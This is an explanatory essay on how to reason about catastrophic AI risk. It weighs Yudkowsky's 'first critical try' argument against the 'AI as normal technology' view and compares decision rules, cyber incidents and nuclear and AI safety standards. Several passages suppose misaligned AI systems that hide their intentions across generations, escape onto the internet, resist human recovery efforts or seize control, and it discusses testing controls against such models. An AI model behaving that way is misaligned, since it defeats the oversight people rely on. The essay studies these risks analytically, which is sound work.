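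The total chance of ruin does not have to keep climbing towards 100%. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 2%. A short dangerous period can therefore be less of a threat than a small risk that never falls.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky worries more about a single moment than about a century of small risks. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in June 2022, argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked.

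Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but argues that they can't learn from an error that kills everyone. He thinks researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful, useful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he believes current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

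Having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost never does. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after engineers had learned enough from safer tests. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also needs the premise that developers will not learn enough from weaker AI systems to make the dangerous ones safe.

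Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, defend this premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after it gains that ability. An online supplement to the book, reproduced in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the analogy of choosing a dictator. If you tested your co-worker Bob by making him the mock dictator of a town, he would know that the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

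Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real opportunity to take over, then watch what it did. To know whether the deception had worked, they would need a good theory of how the AI thinks, and they could not fully test that theory until the opportunity was real.

In May 2026, Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using examples from engineering and war. One is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to receive software updates on Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake.

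NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, the $813 million Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months in space.

The third example is the Maginot Line, which France built to stop a German invasion. French generals had learned from the First World War and could expect to fight many battles in the next one, but they had only one chance to prevent the defeat of 1940. Yudkowsky argues that a war can be unrepeatable even if many of its battles are repeatable.

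These cases are good evidence that a means of correction can itself break, and that experience with similar projects may not be enough. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them as failures. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it failed. France eventually got a second chance because its allies kept fighting, but an AI that defeated everyone would leave no allies to help.

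### Would there be warnings?

An alignment researcher in the same discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that nobody would promote Bob straight from mock dictator to real dictator. Companies will release many generations of Bobs, which will do an intern's work, then a manager's, and perhaps later a mayor's. There would be no warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this highly unlikely and expects a series of growing failures. In the researcher's view, if AI ends in disaster, it will be because people had "many shots and missed them all".

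How reassuring this is depends on whether the generations would hide their intentions for the same reason. If five generations of misaligned models came before one that could take over, and each had an independent 50% chance of revealing its intentions, the chance of no warning would be only 3%. If there were also a 10% chance that all of them waited because they understood that an early attempt would fail, the chance of no warning would rise to about 13%.

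The researcher replies that such patience requires unusual goals. A model would have to care only about taking over, and be loyal enough to its successors to leave the attempt to them. Others in the discussion point out that a misaligned model that expects developers to replace it might try early, even with a 10% chance of success. Both are sensible reasons to expect some warning, but they depend on what the model wants.

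A warning helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. Developers could catch a model plotting, change its training and see no more plots, without knowing whether they had removed the motive or taught the model to hide it. One participant wanted companies to nearly eliminate the failures they can already see before building more capable systems. Another worried that this would encourage companies to mistake lower failure rates for real progress.

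Gradual progress doesn't settle whether a failure would be final. Yudkowsky notes that the German army crossed the Ardennes, a forested region where the French defences were weak, one battalion after another. The French could watch the advance, but they could not rebuild the Maginot Line before the next battalion arrived. People need enough time between the first clear warning and the point where correction becomes impossible.

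### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that there will be enough time. They argue that organisations will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

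Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was cautious and had better safety results than Cruise and Uber, which both left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helps explain the difference. They admit that social media went less well, partly because it was much harder to prove that a company's product had caused a particular harm. Companies may therefore learn more quickly from a crash than from an AI that misleads people in ways nobody can trace.

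The paperclip robot is an easy case because it misbehaves during the test, whereas a deceptive system would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem, but one that developers can work on by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

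They would put the main defences outside the model, such as email filters, secure operating systems, financial controls and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. This partly answers the worry about shared failures. A bank's rule that two people must approve a transfer does not depend on how a model generalised from its training, though it could still fail if the AI persuaded both people.

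Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and keep functioning after it occurs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this as adapting to effects that nobody can foresee, instead of trying to prevent all harm. Many of the policies, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in almost any future.

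Other policies reduce one risk but increase another. Making powerful models widely available would give defenders better tools and avoid dependence on a few companies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting access has the opposite problem. If thousands of services rely on the same model, one flaw can expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour wider access, and say governments should be ready to change course.

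Kapoor and Narayanan restated their case in May 2026, the same month as Yudkowsky, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and that society responded with safer software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported bugs, without restricting access to computers. They acknowledge that attackers had a large advantage for a while, and that AI-assisted attacks put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they think restricting the leading models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are so close behind.

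Their 2026 essay is mainly about people who misuse AI and does not answer the harder case of an AI that would actively resist attempts to recover. Narayanan (2026) also limited the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given that July, saying that the normal-technology view is right unless there is some future discontinuity, for instance through AI that repeatedly improves itself. The two sides therefore agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since a sudden jump in capability is one of the cases that worry Yudkowsky most.

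### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military hackers, had hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files, so paying was useless. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

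Microsoft had released a patch in March for a flaw that NotPetya used, and in May another worm, WannaCry, had used the same flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. Despite this clear warning, many organisations hadn't installed the patch. Even those that had patched most of their machines were vulnerable, because NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter patched ones.

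The Danish shipping company Maersk kept copies of the records that controlled access to its network on about 150 servers, so that each could replace any other. If each server had been out of action 1% of the time, independently, the chance of losing all of them at once would have been 1 in 10^300. The NotPetya malware wiped every one it could reach. A single copy survived because a power cut had disconnected the server in Ghana that held it.

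Maersk used that copy to rebuild. It reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while staff did much of the company's work by hand. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million. One attack had been enough to defeat several layers of defence, but the result was not final. The attack's total losses of $10 billion were roughly 0.01% of the world's economic output that year.

The recovery from NotPetya is strong evidence of resilience to ordinary cyber disasters. A government had released software designed to destroy data, and it spread far beyond Ukraine, but large companies still recovered. Warnings are not always enough, though. WannaCry had exploited the same flaw six weeks earlier and a patch was available, but neither prevented the much more destructive NotPetya attack.

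Maersk's recovery also relied on things NotPetya had not damaged, including computer suppliers, air travel, and electricity and communications in most of the world. NotPetya spread automatically and did not change its methods as Maersk rebuilt. A capable misaligned AI could look for the surviving server in Ghana, attack the suppliers, and try again whenever people restored a system. NotPetya provides no evidence about whether people could recover from such an attack.

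## Which decision rule should govern catastrophic risk?

Governments and companies have to decide how much risk to accept from advanced AI before anyone knows whether people could recover from a failure. Their decisions depend on both their estimates of the risk and the rule they apply to those estimates. Two officials who agree on the probability and severity of every outcome can still make opposite choices if they use different rules.

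### Four rules, four choices

Suppose a government has four options for a powerful new AI system. In the table, "ruin" means a catastrophe from which society never recovers. The government has priced ruin at $50 trillion because it can't do the calculation without a figure.

| Option | Usual result ($ billion) | Bad result ($ billion) | Chance of the bad result | Expected value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
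| A. Release it widely | +100 | Ruin, −50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | +49.9 |
| B. Release it under strict controls | +40 | Ruin, −50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | +39.5 |
| C. Use it only in a few isolated laboratories | +20 | Failed projects, −60 | 1 in 10 | +12 |
| D. Do not use it | 0 | None | None | 0 |

Each of four common rules leads to a different option:

- **Maximise expected value.** Choose the option with the best average result. The government picks A.
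- **Cap the probability of catastrophe.** Reject any option above a set limit, here 1 in 10,000, then take the best average among the rest. The government picks B.
- **Avoid any risk of ruin.** Reject any option that could cause ruin, however unlikely, then take the best average among the rest. The government picks C.
- **Maximin.** Choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The government picks D.

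These invented numbers make the rules disagree as much as possible, and with other numbers some of them would agree. The example also shows where each rule is fragile. The expected-value choice depends on the price the government puts on ruin. A is best at $50 trillion, but B would be best at $61 trillion and C above about $2,800 trillion.

A cap avoids the need for an exact price, but it treats all disasters above the severity threshold alike. Ten projects just under the limit could also together carry a risk of almost 1 in 1,000.

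The other two rules ignore how likely ruin is. If there were also a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous natural disaster whichever option the government chose, each expected value would fall by only $50 million, and nothing would change under the first two rules. But a government that refuses any risk of ruin would have to reject all four options, and one that follows maximin would face the same worst case under each.

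### When the average has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument that expected-value reasoning can fail for catastrophes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should pay to guarantee their descendants one extra dollar's worth of consumption.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is consumption and η measures how quickly the value rises as people get poorer. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much, and 10,000 times as much to someone who consumes a hundredth as much.

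As a simplified example, suppose there is a 99% chance that future people consume as much as people do today, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which consumption is equally likely to be at any level between some floor and today's level.

| Lowest consumption considered possible, as a share of today's | Value today of a guaranteed future dollar |
|---|---|
| 1% | About $2 |
| 0.1% | About $11 |
| 0.01% | About $101 |
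| No floor | Infinite |

The chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level is at most 1 in 10,000, yet different assumptions about consumption that low can move the answer from $2 to infinity. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" also gives an infinite answer, because it assumes we are uncertain about how much the future could vary. When forecasters estimate the spread of a bell curve from limited data, their forecast has a heavier tail than the bell curve. With the usual assumptions about the value of a dollar, the tail is heavy enough to make the average infinite.

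Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. An analyst can cap the possible loss, for instance by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the cap then largely determines the answer, and cost-benefit studies that leave out the tail look more precise than they are.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if a dollar's value rose that way, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Nordhaus also tried extreme assumptions in the climate model, and a catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply and governments did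 nothing. But people could learn that warming was worse than expected and cut emissions faster.

Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't make expected value useless in general. His point about learning is less reassuring for AI, because it assumes that governments will have time to change course. That is a reasonable assumption if AI gives decades of visible warnings before a catastrophe, but not if the catastrophe is a single irreversible failure.

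### Ruin as a separate category

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local, recoverable harms but should not be used for risks of ruin. If an activity could cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, they want whoever proposes it to show that it is safe. Their main reason is that even a small risk of ruin, taken repeatedly, adds up to near certainty.

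Taleb and colleagues say their precautionary principle doesn't apply to crossing the road, because a road accident can't spread to the rest of humanity. This is their reply to the common objection that precaution would stop people from crossing the road. They also exclude nuclear power, because they consider the damage from an accident local enough for normal risk management. But they include genetically modified crops, which could spread and which farmers could not recall.

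This narrows the principle a lot, and whether it applies now depends on how a risk is classified. Many biologists would classify modified crops differently than Taleb and colleagues do. Taleb and colleagues can't settle that disagreement with probabilities, because their rule is meant for cases where no one can estimate them well. The principle would cover AI if a failure could spread everywhere and resist correction, but the two sides in the AI debate disagree about whether one could.

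A ban on all risk of ruin is hard to apply even when people agree on the classification. Option D in the table carries no risk only because the example leaves out everything else that could happen. If advanced AI could help stop an engineered pandemic, refusing to build it would also carry a risk of ruin, and the government would again have to compare probabilities.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

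Maximin has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. In the economist John Harsanyi's classic 1975 example, someone who lives in New York has to choose between a tedious job there and a much better one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so under maximin they must take the tedious job, however safe flying is.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save maximin by limiting when it applies. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) builds on conditions that John Rawls had set out. Decision-makers should use maximin only if:

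- they have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the worst case that maximin guarantees;
- the alternatives have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes have to be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller example does not meet the first two conditions, because people know roughly how safe flying is and the traveller cares a lot about the better job.

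The most common objection to maximin is that anyone who can imagine a disaster could dictate policy. Requiring the disaster to be realistic is meant to prevent this. Without that requirement, maximin is open to Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking can justify opposite policies.

However, a committee would find it hard to decide whether a disaster is realistic without judging how likely it is. If it rules out an alien invasion but keeps an AI takeover on the list, it has roughly estimated their probabilities, even if it never writes down a number. Gardiner's version is therefore closer to a probability cap than it first appears, though it requires much less precision.

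The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical, and in *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule a terrible idea for most regulation. But he describes four situations in which eliminating the worst case can make sense. In two of them, the worst case is so likely or so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would also justify eliminating it. The others are heavy-tailed risks and cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Even in these last two, he hesitates if the precaution is very expensive or would prevent an unlikely but enormous benefit, which he calls a "miracle".

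Although their tone suggests more disagreement, Sunstein and Gardiner both think maximin is most attractive when probabilities are unavailable and safety requires giving up little. For AI, the second condition is harder to meet. Requiring a developer to secure a model's weights probably meets it, but giving up advanced AI for decades probably does not, because the losses might include treatments for diseases that kill millions of people each year.

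### Why security demands rarely shrink

Precautions that are each a small burden can become a large one if people keep adding them and never remove any. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that the logic of security encourages this buildup.

A defence is sufficient if no system that has it will ever suffer a certain bad outcome. It is necessary if every system without it will eventually suffer that outcome. A single successful attack on a protected system refutes a claim of sufficiency. Refuting a claim of necessity would require an unprotected system that will never suffer the outcome, but nobody can observe that a system never will, because the attack might come tomorrow. Herley mentions using a six-character, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't prove that a longer password is unnecessary.

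New attacks can therefore add defences to the list, while no observation can take one off. Herley considers several ways out and finds that none of them works. A company could define security as meeting a set of goals, and auditors could then check the goals, but not whether all of them were needed. A mathematician could prove that a defence is necessary, but only by assuming what attackers are able to do. (An assumption about what attackers *cannot* do is at least open to refutation, as the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 showed.)

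The most promising approach is to ask only whether a defence helps, by comparing people who use it with people who don't. If both groups fare equally well, the defence might seem useless. Herley gives three reasons why this doesn't follow:

- The defence may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may simply have found an easier route for now.
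- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to show a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year and the defence halves that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 47 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of noticing.

These are all good reasons to keep a defence, which is why the problem is so hard to solve. But the effort the defences require adds up. A person who follows the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to 1,362 digits of π. Since nobody can rank the defences by how much they help, people have no good way to choose which ones to ignore. In one survey, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

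Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and the protected group does no better than the unprotected one, the claim that the defence works is wrong. The conditions have to be specific. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always reply that past attackers were not motivated enough. Justifying a safeguard by imagining "a sufficiently capable AI" has the same problem.

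The argument is convincing as logic but less convincing as an account of what organisations do. NIST, whose password advice Herley criticised, recommended in 2017 that organisations stop making people change their passwords on a regular schedule. Critics had shown that these changes did harm because people responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords, though nobody had shown that the changes were unnecessary in Herley's sense. Evidence of harm can therefore be enough to get a security requirement dropped, even when its benefits remain unknown.

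Falsifiability isn't a perfect standard either. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, acknowledge that scientists often disagree about what counts as a refutation. Karl Popper, who made the standard famous, once called Darwin's theory untestable and later retracted that. An untestable claim may still be true. This matters for irreversible failures, where even the claim that a safeguard is *sufficient* can't be tested in practice, because the observation that refuted it would come too late to help.

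### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP emergency shows how hard it is to judge a precaution, even afterwards. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. The team told the PHP Foundation, which spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before publishing the fixes on 21 October.

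The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Taiwanese news report *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) says that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that couldn't install the fix immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down some of its systems, which made parts of Wikipedia unavailable to some readers. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Britain took dozens of official websites offline and that the BBC also rushed to protect its services. Banks in Japan went offline too.

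The expected disaster did not happen. By 22 October, attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Most of the attack code in circulation failed outside the laboratory because modern systems place programs at random locations in memory, and the attacker has to find them first. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

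Troy Hunt, who runs a well-known service for checking whether one's data has leaked, doubts that the shutdowns explain the calm. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, points to the huge number of neglected websites that anyone could have attacked but that came to no harm. In Herley's terms, these sites are the comparison group. On 22 October, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and only about 1 million had the fix, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*.

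This is good evidence that no attacker was using a reliable method of mass attack that week. It is much weaker evidence about the organisations that shut down, because attackers may value a government server far more than an abandoned blog. One group did choose its targets this way. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes how suspected Chinese hackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, cut the list to 240 and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. They left a hidden way back into 22 of them and concentrated on two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. They combined one of the PHP flaws with another to take full control. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no sites that used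 WordPress, the popular publishing software.

Whittaker credits the months of secrecy with preventing many break-ins, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Hunt's comparison of sites with and without the fix can't test the effect of secrecy, because keeping the details from attackers would have protected both groups equally.

It is easier to defend the decision to shut down than to show that the shutdowns worked. Suppose a day offline costs an organisation $50,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million. Closing for a day is worthwhile on average if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. On 21 October a security manager could reasonably have believed that it was. The precaution was also cheap and easy to reverse, so it came close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for maximin. But the agencies could have made their advice easier to assess by predicting,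 for example, that a reliable mass attack would appear within three days. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

### Probabilities and fixed requirements in five industries

Engineers in dangerous industries seldom rely on a single rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025), a review, compares five industries and finds that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements. A fixed requirement specifies a difficult situation and a standard for coping with it, and the design passes or fails regardless of how rare the situation is.

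| Industry | How it uses probability | What it treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimates how often a reactor core would suffer damage and what would follow | The plant must survive listed accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, under pessimistic assumptions |
| Aviation | Scores hazards by likelihood and severity | An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
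| Cybersecurity | Simulates annual losses in money | Scores flaws by severity, largely leaving aside the chance of an attack |
| Finance | Estimates how large a loss is likely on a bad day | Banks must withstand set scenarios, such as a severe recession |
| Submarines | Studies new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries | The US Navy demands checkable evidence that the hull will stay watertight |

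Fields combine probabilities and worst-case reasoning in very different proportions. Banks rely mainly on probabilities. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept them for certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, because a severity score describes a flaw but does not require anyone to withstand an attack.

A cap on the probability of an AI catastrophe would not distinguish one that kills a thousand people from one that kills a billion. Banks face a similar problem with "value at risk", the loss that a bank should exceed on, say, only 5% of days. Two portfolios can each have a value at risk of $1 million, even though one loses an average of $1.2 million on its worst 5% of days and the other loses $50 million. Banks therefore also calculate the average loss beyond the limit, and a government that capped the probability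 of catastrophe would need a similar second measure.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both approaches, and that for some harms the probability "must be zero". The first conclusion follows from their survey, but the second does not. A fixed requirement doesn't bring a risk down to zero, because events can be worse than engineers planned for. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was protected against tsunamis of about 6 metres when one of about 14 metres struck in 2011.

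They admit that AI developers can't yet meet such requirements. Nobody can list all the situations a general-purpose model will face, models can get around developers' rules, and developers can't directly test what would happen if they lost control of a model. They recommend research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who insisted on a probability of exactly zero would have to prohibit the most capable systems. That policy is coherent, but it is far more drastic than what any of the five industries does.

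### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators treat accidents and attacks differently. For accidents, they can estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for serious damage to the core. If 400 reactors only just met that benchmark, there would be one such accident about every 25 years on average.

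The NRC has no comparable failure rate for terrorists, who choose when and where to strike. It instead defines a "design basis threat", an attacker that every plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes a well-trained group that is willing to kill and die, carries automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The group can attack in several teams and use vehicle bombs, boats or a cyber attack. The exact number of attackers and some details of their weapons are secret. At least once every three years, the NRC stages a mock assault on each plant to see whether the guards can stop it.

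A design basis threat has an upper limit, like the attackers that cryptographers plan for. American nuclear plants don't have to defeat a foreign army, which is the government's job. A design basis threat also meets much of Herley's demand for clear conditions. The defence has failed if the mock attackers reach their target, and nobody can dismiss a successful defence by saying that the attackers were not motivated enough.

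Someone still has to decide where to set the limit, and the companies that pay for the guards have a reason to keep it low. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat after the industry objected. The removal gave the impression that the staff had considered what companies could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do.

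AI developers could use the same method against human attackers, for instance by requiring a laboratory to protect its models from a hacking team with a stated budget, a year to work and one insider. Such a description is harder to write for a misaligned AI, because its abilities may change with each new model. A regulator could still specify what the AI can access and how many attempts it gets, then test the controls by having the best available model try to defeat them.

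### Do AI rules set a number?

AI policy has borrowed the terms likelihood and severity from these industries, but mostly not their numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words such as "unlikely" or "critical". The code sets no maximum acceptable probability for a catastrophe. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable.

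OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, roughly quantifies the severity of the harms it covers, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not set a maximum probability for them. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as "low" in its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger rules the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

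| Rule or proposal | How it treats likelihood | How it treats severity | Numerical cap on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark for reactors | A yearly frequency | Serious damage to the core | Yes, as a benchmark: 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Airliner requirement | A rate per hour of operation | Catastrophic failure | Yes: 1 in a billion per hour |
| EU code of practice | Companies estimate it, in words or numbers | Companies estimate it, in words or numbers | No |
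| OpenAI's framework | No set maximum | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic's assessment | Rates the overall risk "low" | Covers high-stakes behaviour | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory assessments and outside tests | Part of the same assessments | No, though they suggest a waiting period in days |

Without a number, these rules are hard to compare or enforce. One company's "low" might mean 1 in 100 and another's 1 in a million. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers estimate the risk and a regulator checks it against a limit set in advance, but they leave the limit itself to democratic debate. Because risks add up across companies, the limit would have to cover all of them together. If society would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and ten companies were building comparable systems, each company's share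 would be only about 1 in 100,000.

A regulator would then have to decide whether to believe an estimate that small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that the argument behind a tiny probability may itself be wrong. Suppose a developer's model puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The developer would exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 even though its own estimate was a tenth of that limit.

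A cap on the risk of catastrophe should account for the chance that the risk calculation is wrong, which for AI is probably far above 1 in 1,000. Regulators could set firmer limits on things they can measure, such as how often testers get past a safeguard or how long a company takes to shut a system down. Those limits would be easier to enforce, but officials would still have to judge how much better results on these measures reduce the chance of catastrophe.
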